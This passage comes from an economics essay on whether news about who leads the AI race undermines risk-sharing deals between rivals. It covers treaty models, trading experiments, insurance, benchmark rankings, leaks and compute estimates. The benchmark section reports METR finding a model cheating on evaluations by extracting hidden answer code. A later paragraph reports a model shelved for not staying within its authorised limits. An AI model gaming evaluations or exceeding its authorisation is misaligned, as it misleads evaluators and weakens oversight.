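Side payments can often preserve a treaty after the news. In the three-country example, the first country needs at least 10.5 to stay. The third receives 36 inside the treaty and would get 22.5 outside, so it would pay up to 13.5 to keep the treaty. Any payment between 10.5 and 13.5 from the third country to the first keeps all three in, and the total returns to 54.

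More generally, a treaty can hold together if its members' combined payoff at least covers what each would get by leaving alone. Finus and Pintassilgo considered payments that give every member this minimum and divide whatever is left. The results depend on the number of countries:

| Number of countries | Which timing gives the highest average total when side payments are possible? |
|---|---|
| 3 | Joining before or after learning gives the same total |
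| 4 to 9 | Joining and setting targets before learning |
| 10 or more | Joining after learning |

The reversal at ten countries occurs because the stakes run from 1 to the number of countries, so adding countries also makes their stakes more unequal. A country with a large stake can gain so much from others' efforts that it can pay several of them to join. The treaty can then have more than three members, which never happens if countries join before learning their stakes. Ten countries with similar stakes would not necessarily do better by waiting to learn them before joining.

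The effect of news also depends on what it is about. Finus and Pintassilgo considered a case where every country has the same stake but nobody knows how large it is. Three countries join the treaty no matter when they learn the stake, and learning it before setting targets makes everyone better off on average, because they can match their efforts to the size of the problem. News about the total gains from AI could be useful in the same way, even to countries that would be worse off learning how those gains will be divided.

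When countries are uncertain about who can reduce pollution most cheaply, the results again favour learning. With side payments, learning before setting targets is always better, whether countries join before or after learning. Without side payments, the best arrangement is to join first and set targets after learning the costs. Joining after learning is worse than never learning with seven or fewer countries, but better with eight or more.

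Other economists, including Kolstad and Ulph, have also found that learning can harm cooperation. But these models are simple, and real countries differ in more than one way. In *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2009) used a climate model with several world regions that differ in both the costs and the benefits of reducing emissions. They allowed side payments between the regions and reached much more positive conclusions about learning than economists had with the simple models.

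How far this applies to AI depends on what a treaty does to outsiders. A treaty to reduce the risk of an AI disaster resembles a climate treaty, because it also makes countries that stay out safer, and they may hope to benefit without joining. A sharing deal could instead hurt outsiders if its members pooled their computing power and became more likely to win the race. Finus and Pintassilgo point out that when cooperation hurts outsiders, countries have strong incentives to join, and a treaty that includes everyone typically forms.

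Side payments may also be harder to arrange for AI than for the climate. The country that expects to win would often have the least to gain from restraint, so its rivals would have to compensate it for joining. If news showed that this leader was further ahead, it would demand more, and the others would have less to offer from their own prospects in AI. They would need to offer money, trade concessions or something else the leader couldn't simply take after winning.

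## Laboratory and insurance markets when news comes before the contract

The models assume that people know how much they dislike risk and choose accordingly. Real people may like trading for other reasons, or turn down insurance that would suit them. Experiments can test whether people want to trade before the news arrives, and insurance markets show how sellers respond when the news comes before the contract.

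### A vote on who should hear the news

The US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes company filings online through EDGAR, so anyone can now read documents that only a few institutions used to see. To find out whether this helps investors, Bodoff, Levecq and Zhang had students trade an invented asset and vote on how many of them should be informed about it (*EDGAR on the internet*, 2006). Their companion chapter, *Information Distribution and Attitudes Toward Risk in an Experimental Market of Risky Assets* (2005), describes the procedure.

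The experiment took place at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, in 12 sessions of 12 business undergraduates, none of whom had traded before. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and each student received at least HK$160 (about US$20) plus whatever they earned by trading.

At the start of each trading period, six randomly chosen students received two units of the asset and the other six received none. Each unit paid 0, 70 or 100 francs (the experiment's currency) with equal probability, or 56.7 francs on average. Every student could borrow up to 1,000 francs to trade. A student with two units could reduce their risk by selling one to a student with none. If all the students were equally risk-averse, each would end up with one unit.

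Before trading began, the experimenters gave news about the payout to nobody, to a random half of the students, or to everyone. In some sessions the news ruled out one of the three payouts, and in the others it revealed the exact payout.

Students traded for two periods under each of two conditions, then voted anonymously on which condition to use in the next period, and the majority decided. When voting, the students did not know whether they would start with any units or be among the informed, so they had a financial reason to choose the condition that was best for an average trader.

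Theory ranks no news first, news for everyone second and news for half last, because informing only half adds adverse selection to the lost insurance. The students voted differently:

| Choice | Votes with partial news | Votes with complete news |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed or everyone informed | 41 to 31 | 62 to 10 |
| Half informed or everyone informed | 51 to 21 | 60 to 12 |
| Half informed or nobody informed | 49 to 23 | 28 to 44 |

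Bodoff and colleagues summarized the result as a preference for news for half over no news, and for no news over news for all. Adding the two columns together gives that ranking, though news for half beats no news by only 77 votes to 67. In the separate columns, students preferred news for half when the news was partial, but no news when it was complete.

The choice between informing nobody and informing everyone comes closest to testing the Hirshleifer effect. Once everyone knows exactly what the asset will pay, nobody can insure against a low payout, and students voted 62 to 10 against this condition. Partial news leaves some risk to share, and the vote against it was 41 to 31, which could easily be chance.

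### How much of the vote insurance can explain

The direction of the 62 to 10 vote fits Hirshleifer's argument, but the insurance at stake was worth very little. The 2005 chapter assumes that a student who earns *w* francs in a period has a utility of −exp(−*w*/600). We can calculate the certainty equivalent of one period under each condition from the expected utilities it reports.

| Who hears the news | Certainty equivalent of one period, in francs |
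|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.8 |
| Everyone, partial news | 52.4 |
| Everyone, complete news | 51.3 |
| Half, complete news | 49.7 |

By this measure, a student should have given up at most 1.5 francs, about 3% of the period's value, to prevent a complete announcement. At the prices and holdings the students actually reached, they were only about 0.3 francs better off without news.

Students who were more risk-averse would have valued the insurance more, but the prices actually paid are evidence against this explanation. Risk-averse buyers should pay less than the average payout of 56.7 francs, since they are taking on someone else's risk, yet units sold for around 70 francs in the periods without news. The students still spread the risk. Those who started with two units kept 1.27 on average, and those who started with none ended up with 0.73.

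Bodoff and colleagues suggested that the students valued information but disliked having to keep whatever they had been given. Some may have enjoyed trading, which was pointless once everyone knew the payout. Each student had seen only two periods of each condition before voting, so a lucky or unlucky payout could have influenced the vote. Students in the same session saw the same payouts, so their votes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent choices.

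Insurance was worth so little partly because every unit of the asset paid the same amount. Selling a unit spread the risk over more people, but no student did well when the asset paid nothing. Rivals in an AI race have much more to gain from insuring each other because one wins when the other loses. In the two-power model with square-root utility, each country values an even split at 5,000 units and the race at 2,550. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how strongly AI rivals would object to early news.

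### Why students liked unequal information

The students' preference for informing half of them over informing everyone is harder to reconcile with risk aversion. In the half-informed market, students who knew that a unit would pay nothing could sell it to students who didn't know this. When this happened, the informed made an average of 23 francs and the uninformed lost the same amount. When a unit was about to pay 70 francs, the two groups earned similar amounts, with the informed making 72 francs and the uninformed 68.

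The average student trader's actual profit was about half a franc lower in the half-informed market than in the fully informed one. Even a mild preference for unequal information could have outweighed this small difference.

Bodoff and colleagues proposed several reasons for such a preference. Students may have enjoyed a small gamble on whether they would be informed but disliked the larger gamble on the payout. They may have overestimated their chance of being chosen, although the experimenters told them it was 50%. Or they may have thought they were clever enough to avoid trouble when uninformed and to exploit others when informed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

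An AI developer could make the same mistake if it opposes publication because it expects to know more than its rivals. But developers are not randomly assigned new roles every few minutes, as the students were. A developer with better tests or better intelligence about its competitors may have good reason to expect an advantage, so opposing publication may not be a mistake.

Bodoff and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found none that had measured whether the average trader was better off before knowing who would be informed. Later experiments on public information have mostly tested whether traders rely on it too heavily, and cleaner tests of the Hirshleifer effect are hard to find. Such a test would give people opposite risks and let them insure each other, with a public announcement sometimes before the contract and sometimes after. It would also measure how much they would pay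 to delay the announcement, since a vote shows which condition people prefer but not how strongly.

### Whether people take the insurance on offer

The experimental market in *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets* (Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele, 2014) would suit such a test. Groups of ten people traded shares in an ice-cream maker and a glove maker. An ice-cream share paid 100 units of currency in hot weather and nothing in cold weather, while a glove share did the opposite. Each person started with 500 units of cash and ten shares in one of the two companies.

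Someone with ten glove shares would finish with 1,500 units if the weather was cold and 500 if it was hot. Swapping five of them for ice-cream shares would guarantee 1,000 units. If everyone faced the same weather and heard the forecast before trading, nobody would agree to this swap.

Baghestanian and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other group members' holdings, not the effect of a forecast. Without this information, 90% of participants traded to reduce their risk, but on average they kept substantial risk that they could have removed. The experiment supports the assumption that most people want insurance, but not that they will buy all they can. If AI rivals also left much of their risk uninsured, early news would harm them less than the models predict.

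Seeing other people's holdings reduced the remaining exposure by 36% by the end of the experiment and made earnings 34% less variable. People took the least risk when the experimenters highlighted the lowest earner after each period. When they highlighted the highest earner instead, total risk did not differ significantly from that in markets with no information about others.

News can therefore change how much insurance people want, even when it reveals nothing about the outcome. Participants responded to one another's holdings, which carried no information about the weather. A public ranking of AI companies might similarly make coming first seem more important and lead a company to value a guaranteed share less. However, the participants competed for symbolic recognition in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence about companies or governments.

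Another experiment tested whether people protect themselves from better-informed trading partners. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani and Guarino gave people clues about an asset's value and let them set prices at which they would buy or sell. In some versions, people could gain from trade only at each other's expense, so they should all have refused to trade. They traded at first, and nearly stopped only after they had gained experience.

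B needed the same caution in the earlier pooling example, because A's consent to an even split was a sign that A was about to lose. Traders can learn this caution by repeatedly losing small sums. Governments negotiating a single deal over advanced AI would have no such practice, and might sign a deal that a better-informed rival was too eager to accept.

### Choosing rules for AI without knowing one's position

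A fair rule may be easier to agree on when nobody knows who will benefit from it. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. He thought they would give priority to whoever was worst off.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company, tested this idea on principles for AI systems in five studies with 2,508 participants. Two of them, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, described the results in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023). People who did not know whether they would be advantaged were more likely to choose a principle that favoured the worst off. They most often preferred it to one that produced the largest total benefit but favoured people already doing well.

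The studies show that people choose different rules when they know their own position. They do not test insurance, because the participants chose a principle rather than trading away a risk of their own. A participant might favour the worst off for fear of being among them, which would be a kind of insurance, or because it seemed fair. Weidinger and Gabriel interpreted the choices as showing a concern for fairness.

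The result suggests that news about who is ahead could make it harder for AI rivals to agree on generous terms for the loser, even if nobody is thinking about insurance. But the participants were members of the British public who answered online, and Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept. Leaders who represent a company or country may feel less free than these participants to give up an advantage for the sake of fairness.

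### Storm and flood cover

In ordinary insurance, both buyers and sellers can respond to news. When a hurricane approaches, American property insurers commonly stop selling new policies in its path. The federal National Flood Insurance Program instead uses a waiting period, normally 30 days, before a new policy takes effect, with exceptions such as coverage required for a new mortgage.

Suppose a flood would cause $200,000 of damage to a house, and each year there is a 2% chance of a forecast that the house will flood. Half of these forecasts prove correct, and no flood comes without one, so the yearly chance of a flood is 1%. A premium of $2,000 a year covers the average loss.

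If the owner waits for the forecast and the insurer adjusts its price, there is a 98% chance that cover will be unnecessary and a 2% chance that it will cost $100,000. The average cost is still $2,000, but the owner now bears the risk of a dangerous forecast, which is the Hirshleifer effect. After a dangerous forecast, the owner and insurer could still trade the remaining 50% risk, just as AI rivals can still sign a deal after inconclusive news.

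If the insurer cannot change its price from $2,000, owners will wait for a dangerous forecast and then buy cover for an average loss of $100,000. This resembles adverse selection, since the policy attracts only people who will probably claim. But the buyers have no private information. The insurer sees the same public forecast and loses money because it cannot raise its price in response.

A 30-day delay deals with this second problem. People who buy in response to a forecast still get no cover for that flood, but the insurer can keep its price low for people who buy early. Halting sales when a storm is near does the same, though an insurer may also stop selling because one hurricane could damage thousands of its customers' houses at once. These practices show that insurers take the timing of news seriously, but do not show how much insurance is lost.

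Two AI rivals have no insurer that can offer both of them a standing price and spread the risk over many other customers, so each has to insure the other. When news favours one rival, that rival has no reason to keep offering the old terms, and a delay before the deal takes effect would not change that. A delay could deter a rival that expects to lose from signing at the last minute, but the favourite can already prevent this by refusing to sign.

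### Genetic tests and who can still buy cover

A genetic test can also reveal a risk before a person has insured against it. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic results to refuse coverage or set premiums. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term-care insurance.

Huntington's disease, which gradually damages the brain, makes the two mechanisms easy to compare. The child of a parent with the disease usually has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a test can confirm or rule it out years before symptoms appear. Suppose everyone who inherits it will need care costing $200,000, and nobody else will need any. Before the test, insurance priced to break even on average costs $100,000.

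If insurers see the test result, they will charge a carrier of the gene $200,000, and at that price the policy provides no insurance. Someone without the gene will not need cover. As in Hirshleifer's argument, the test has removed the uncertainty that allowed people to share the risk.

If only the customer sees the result, a policy priced at $100,000 will attract carriers and lose $100,000 on each. Insurers will then raise the price to $200,000 or stop selling, which is adverse selection. Carriers end up no better off than if the results were public, so an observer can't tell from a high price or a refusal alone whether adverse selection or public news caused it.

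The two differ in how they affect people who have not taken the test. If insurers see every result, they also know who has none, and can still sell those people cover for $100,000. If results are secret, insurers cannot distinguish an untested person from a carrier who is hiding a result, so secrecy can deprive people of insurance even when they know nothing about their own risk.

AI rivals could face the same difficulty. A developer that has not yet tested its most advanced system might sincerely want to share the risk, but it cannot easily prove that it has no results, so its rival may suspect that it has seen bad ones. An agreement to register important tests before running them could help, because each side would then know whether the other had learned anything, even if the results stayed secret.

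Law can preserve some insurance after a test by requiring insurers to charge people who test positive the same as everyone else. People with lower risks then pay part of the cost, and the arrangement lasts only if enough of them stay insured. A government can encourage or compel them to stay. Between rival states, the favourite would pay more than its own risk justified, and it could leave.

### Better public data on countries

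Countries that share economic risks are more like AI rivals than an insurer's customers are, because no court can enforce the countries' agreements. *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2015) estimated how much countries would gain from better public data about their economies.

The quality of such data varies greatly. The Penn World Table, an international database of national incomes, grades each country's figures from A to D. Of the 39 industrial countries, 28 had an A or a B, while 106 of the 109 developing countries had a C or a D. Developing countries also share less of their risk with others, so their consumption falls more when their income does.

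As in their later paper, better public data helps only if private news is accurate enough. Adding one kind of signal at a time separates the Hirshleifer effect from adverse selection. When only public signals become more accurate, the Hirshleifer effect makes countries worse off. They lose even more when only private signals improve, and the additional loss comes from adverse selection.

Denderski and Stoltenberg also give a condition under which countries can share risk without anybody to enforce the agreement:

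β ≥ [u′(*y*ₕ) / u′(*y*ₗ)] × 1 / (2 − *z*₁ − *z*₂).

Here β is how much a country values consumption next year relative to this year. The first fraction compares the value of a little extra income in a good year, *y*ₕ, with its value in a bad year, *y*ₗ. For a country with a high income and good private news, *z*₁ is the chance of another high income when the public news is good, and *z*₂ is the chance when it is bad.

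The next table gives the lowest β that satisfies the condition and so guarantees some risk sharing. It uses the paper's logarithmic utility and income variation, with accuracies chosen for illustration. The paper sets β at 0.85.

| Accuracy of private news | β needed without public news | β needed if public news is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 65% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
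| 70% | 1.01 | 0.83 |

If private news is right 65% or 70% of the time, countries meet the condition only when they also have the public news. In the first row, the public news does not affect whether countries can share risk, but it still reduces how much they share. Countries that fail the condition may be able to share risk in simpler ways, such as an agreement that ignores past payments.

Denderski and Stoltenberg calculated that better public data on developing countries would be worth as much to those countries as a permanent increase in consumption of up to 0.83%. Industrial countries would gain up to 0.26%, although their own data would not change. They would benefit because the two groups also share risk with each other.

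These figures come from a model fitted to data on income and consumption, not from observing a country before and after it improved its statistics. In the model, the two groups differ in how much risk they share because their information differs. If developing countries share less risk for other reasons, such as a history of default or limited access to foreign lenders, better data would help them less.

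The percentages do not apply to AI. The countries in the model face ordinary variations in income, with a standard deviation of about 25%, while the loser of an AI race could be left with almost nothing. The countries also keep to their agreement because they fear losing future help, which a decisive winner would not fear. Before the race is decided, though, public evidence could serve a similar purpose to the model's data by making it harder for a rival to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

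## What evaluations, leaks and data-centre construction reveal about who will win

News about AI rivals can take away their chance to insure one another only if it changes their perceived odds of winning. Whether it does depends on how reliably the news shows who is ahead today and how long that ranking will last. A reliable ranking that changes every few weeks is a poor guide to a race that may take years, so a rough estimate of something that changes slowly, such as each rival's computing power, may be more useful.

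### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead. The median model held it for about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as 100 days.

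These figures overstate how often the leading company changes, because companies often beat their own records. A later Epoch AI dataset, from 1 September 2026, lists the company behind each record. It also includes 17 record-holders after GPT-4, but in eight cases one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead passed between companies only nine times, and each company typically kept it for about 11 weeks.

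| Company | Times it took the lead from another company | Days in the lead, February 2024 to June 2026 | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 5% |

We can use the same dates to check how often the company in the lead on a given day also led a year later. For days between February 2024 and June 2025, it did about 64% of the time. Two unrelated days would have matched just as often because OpenAI led so much of the time, so the figure isn't evidence that leads persist. Whenever Anthropic or Google was ahead, another company was ahead a year later. A forecaster who ignored the current ranking and always bet that OpenAI would lead a year later would have been right 92% of the time.

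Two years of one industry is a small sample, and OpenAI's dominance has weakened since. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies up to a record score of 174. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set that record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, three of the 12 changes came in the five months after June.

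Even a clear gap can close quickly. In the September data, Google's best model was about five points below the record, or more than four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. By November, Fable 5.2 had to pass Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November. Whoever led on 9 November had little time to use that lead in a negotiation.

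### How precisely tests rank the leaders

The top four models in Epoch's September data were Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Each score has a 90% confidence interval of about three points in either direction. Three points is about 11 weeks of progress, which is more than the typical lead.

The order at the top also depends on when Epoch calculates it. In the data behind its count of lead changes, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Fable 5. By September the two had swapped places, though neither model had changed. Epoch adds new benchmarks to the index and then re-estimates every score. It added seven in the weeks before the count came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026).

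If the errors in the two scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the September figures would give Fable 5 about a 61% chance of being the better model. The true figure could be higher or lower, because both models take many of the same tests and their errors may be related. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method Epoch has since adopted that allows direct comparisons between models. The index is much better at separating the top group from the rest. The same calculation gives a 99% chance that Fable 5 was better than Google's best model at the time.

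Single tests can be harder to interpret than the index. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI models in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between steps and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

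The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also describes how a misleading comparison spread. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the second harness with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard one. With both models in the standard harness, the scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

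OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In July it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history had tripled its scores. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

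The standard harness treats every company alike, while the other is closer to how customers use OpenAI's models. Astra is far ahead of Sol on both, so the dispute is about the size of the lead. But a rival that compared its own standard score with Astra's 99.9% would overestimate how far behind it was. A score that close to 100% also leaves almost no room to measure the next improvement.

Time horizons are even less certain. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one software task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts such attempts:

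| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. Globaia gives a four-month doubling time for time horizons, and at that rate going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about 18 months. The interval in the first row alone covers 12 months of progress. Rivals whose real positions differ by a few weeks cannot tell from such an imprecise measurement who is ahead.

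A rival might also ask who controlled the result. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. METR also used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models, so a rival may give that judgement less weight.

Harder tests may restore some precision. In June, Epoch and METR launched MirrorCode, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes working for weeks. The best early score was 56%, which left room to distinguish better models. But companies can choose which results to emphasize. Anthropic's November comparison put Fable 5.2 ahead on most tests, though Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

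### The gap between the United States and China

The ranking of countries has been much more stable than the ranking of companies. American companies made every model that held the record on Epoch's index, from GPT-4 to Fable 5, but the size of the gap between countries has changed.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models in cyber attacks. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

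That range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier, so it may be more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

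AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, or assuming that Chinese developers would soon match the large jump in cyber skills that two American models made in April 2026. A later test supports the second warning. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. On Epoch's general index, however, Kimi K3 matched the level American models had first reached just over four months earlier. The gap between the countries therefore depends on which ability matters for winning.

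Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for China's AI progress. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max came out a month before GLM-5.2 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the conversion from points to months is uncertain too.

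For a deal between the United States and China, America's persistent lead matters more than these differences. It makes an American victory more likely than not, but both governments already know about it. Only a surprise, such as proof that China had caught up or had fallen two years behind, would change the odds much.

### What leaks add

Public tests mostly cover models that are released or about to be. A leak can reveal what a company is developing, which may be a better guide to who will lead next year. But the leaker chooses what to disclose, and outsiders often cannot check it.

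In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. The report gave no measure of the model's capability, so a rival trying to estimate its own odds could not tell whether OpenAI had a problem that would delay it by months or a very capable model it was not yet willing to sell.

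Whatever the problem was, it did not keep OpenAI from releasing new models for long. TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Astra as released on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report. A rival using the leak to demand better terms would have had to complete the deal before then. The successor's release doesn't show that OpenAI had solved the original problem, so the leak may still contain useful information about safety.

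Spying gives information to one rival without making it public. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical listening device in October 2026. If such a device passes a company's results to a competitor, adverse selection can prevent a risk-sharing deal even though no public news has changed the odds of who will win.

Companies sometimes disclose unreleased work on purpose. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing. The proof is good evidence that the model can do difficult mathematics, but it doesn't show how the model compares with any unreleased OpenAI or Google models. A company also has little reason to publicize the problems its model failed to solve.

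thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining has improved over time, and has urged other companies to do the same. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A steady improvement reveals progress in a company's basic methods, and that progress probably lasts longer than a lead on a leaderboard. But perplexity also depends on the text used and on how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies' figures can be used to rank them only if both use the same text and the same measure.

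### What a data centre shows from outside

A company can keep a model secret, but it can't hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch estimates the power of large AI data centres from satellite images, construction permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because much of it is outdoors and nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The number, type and size of the cooling units therefore indicate how much power the site can use. The estimate is rough, since a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans run or how much spare capacity the owner has installed.

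In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, used 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, the site could run roughly 470,000 to 630,000 chips. Even an exact power figure therefore leaves a wide range of possible chip counts, and newer chips do more work per kilowatt. Bogaart and colleagues point out that performance in running AI models can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests.

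Power also doesn't show how the owner uses the chips. One company may devote most of a site to training its next model, while another serves customers or rents the chips to a competitor. Companies spread their work over several sites, so the owner of the largest site may not have the most total computing power.

xAI itself is a good example of how little one large site proves. Its best model in Epoch's September data, Grok 4.6, scored 156.2, a level that OpenAI had reached six months earlier. No xAI model had ever held the record. Better algorithms, training data or researchers can evidently outweigh a lead in construction. It is also possible that the benefits of Colossus 2 had not yet appeared in a released model, because training and testing take months.

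Computing power looks more decisive when we compare countries. Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that new capacity doubles every nine months. If its total grew at that rate, China would need about 26 months to reach the current American total, several times the gap AISI measured in models.

A large lead can still erode when capacity grows fast. If additions double every nine months, about half of all capacity is less than nine months old, so a rival that started buying most of the new chips could overtake the leader within a couple of years. Outsiders would see this coming, since data centres take a long time to build and chips cross borders in large numbers. But they might be misled, because a chip's location doesn't show who controls it; a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad,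 and an American company can build data centres there.

### Turning a ranking into odds

The following illustration shows how quickly a lead loses its value as a forecast. Suppose two laboratories swap the lead at random, and a swap is equally likely in every week. If λ is the rate of swaps per week, today's leader will also be leading after *t* weeks with probability

½ × (1 + e^(−2λ*t*)).

A median lead of seven weeks corresponds to a λ of about 0.1. The table uses the formula for several medians.

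| Median time between changes | Still leading after 4 weeks | After 26 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (models on Epoch's index) | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 weeks (companies on the same index) | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 year | 95% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 3 years | 98% | 90% | 82% |

Epoch's index changes so fast that knowing who leads today does not help predict who will lead in a year, though it gives some indication of who will win if the race will end within a month. Rivals therefore need to estimate when the race will end before they can decide what a ranking means for a risk-sharing deal.

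Imprecise tests make the forecast even less reliable. Suppose a published score has a 61% chance of identifying the better laboratory, as in the comparison of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the race will end in seven weeks. The laboratory with the higher score then has only about a 53% chance of winning.

The swaps in this illustration are equally likely in both directions, but OpenAI led Epoch's index four-fifths of the time. If the swaps were unequal, the stronger laboratory would have better odds. That advantage would come from its budget, staff and methods, and a rival could know about it without seeing the latest score.

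A lead in computing power might last longer. Suppose it gives one side a 70% chance of winning, though nobody has measured how often the side with more computing power wins. In the two-power model, the surplus from a deal would fall from 9,800 units at even odds to about 9,350, and both sides would still accept an even split. If the countries were less cautious, with square-root utility, the surplus would fall from 4,900 to about 4,120. The favourite would then need at least 4,942 of the 10,000 units, so it would only just accept an even split.

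Suppose both sides already know about the computing lead when someone publishes the imprecise score. The favourite's chance of winning would rise from 70% to about 72% if the score favoured it, and fall to about 68% otherwise. With logarithmic utility, the average surplus would fall by only 16 units. A single leaderboard result would therefore do very little to threaten a sharing deal, even if we generously assume that the race will end in seven weeks.

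### Which news should matter most

Rivals should pay more attention to news about computing power than to the latest ranking of models. Computing power changes more slowly, every developer needs it, and outsiders can estimate it without a company's cooperation. A new export restriction, a large chip purchase or a cancelled data centre could change the odds for years, but the completion of a site that everyone has watched for 18 months should change them very little.

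A leak about a new training method could change the odds even more, though such news would be rare and hard to verify. A method that worked much better than existing ones could outweigh a large difference in computing power if competitors couldn't copy it. If they could copy it within months, it would affect the odds only in a short race.

The quick turnover among models suggests that copying, or independent discovery, has been fairly easy so far. An Epoch AI review of 2025 found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models. This evidence is about products that rivals could buy and study. A company that kept its best system for its own use would be harder to imitate.

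### If automated research made a lead permanent

Past lead changes may be a poor guide if AI systems take over AI research. People now do much of the work, and they can change employers or read one another's papers. If a company's models did the research, better models would produce better successors sooner, and the leader might pull away.

Suppose a company's first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path but starts two months later. When the rival starts, the first company is about 12% more capable. When the first company finishes its fifth doubling, just over 23 months after it began, it is about 3.6 times as capable as its rival, though still two months ahead. If every doubling took 12 months, the gap would stay at about 12%.

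In such a race, a lead of a few weeks at the right moment could decide who wins. The median of seven weeks would then soon stop applying, and rivals who relied on it would be too slow to treat a new leader as the favourite.

There are some signs that AI progress is accelerating. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points, or five months of progress, above the trend Epoch had fitted to earlier reasoning models. The comparison is imprecise because Epoch revises its scores. For example, GPT-4 is at 122 in Globaia's chart but was at 126 in the September data. Linford reported that evaluators believed Anthropic's pace had doubled. In October, thezvi wrote that forecasts of when AI would begin to improve itself kept moving closer.

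But faster progress doesn't make a lead permanent if every company speeds up together. Google and OpenAI released new flagships within nine days of Fable 5.2, which we would not expect if they could no longer catch up with Anthropic. Released models are weak evidence of this, though, because a company that was pulling away might keep its best systems for research.
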